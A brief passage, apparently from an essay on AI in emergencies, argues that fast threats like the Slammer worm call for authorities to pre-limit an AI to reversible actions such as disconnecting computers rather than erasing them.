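The calculation also depends on the speed of the threat. Waiting three minutes for a manager's approval makes almost no difference when a hospital needs a ventilator tomorrow, but it would make the AI's response useless against a worm that spreads as fast as Slammer did. In that case, the authority would have to limit in advance what the AI can do, for example by letting it disconnect computers but not erase them, so that people could reverse its mistakes.
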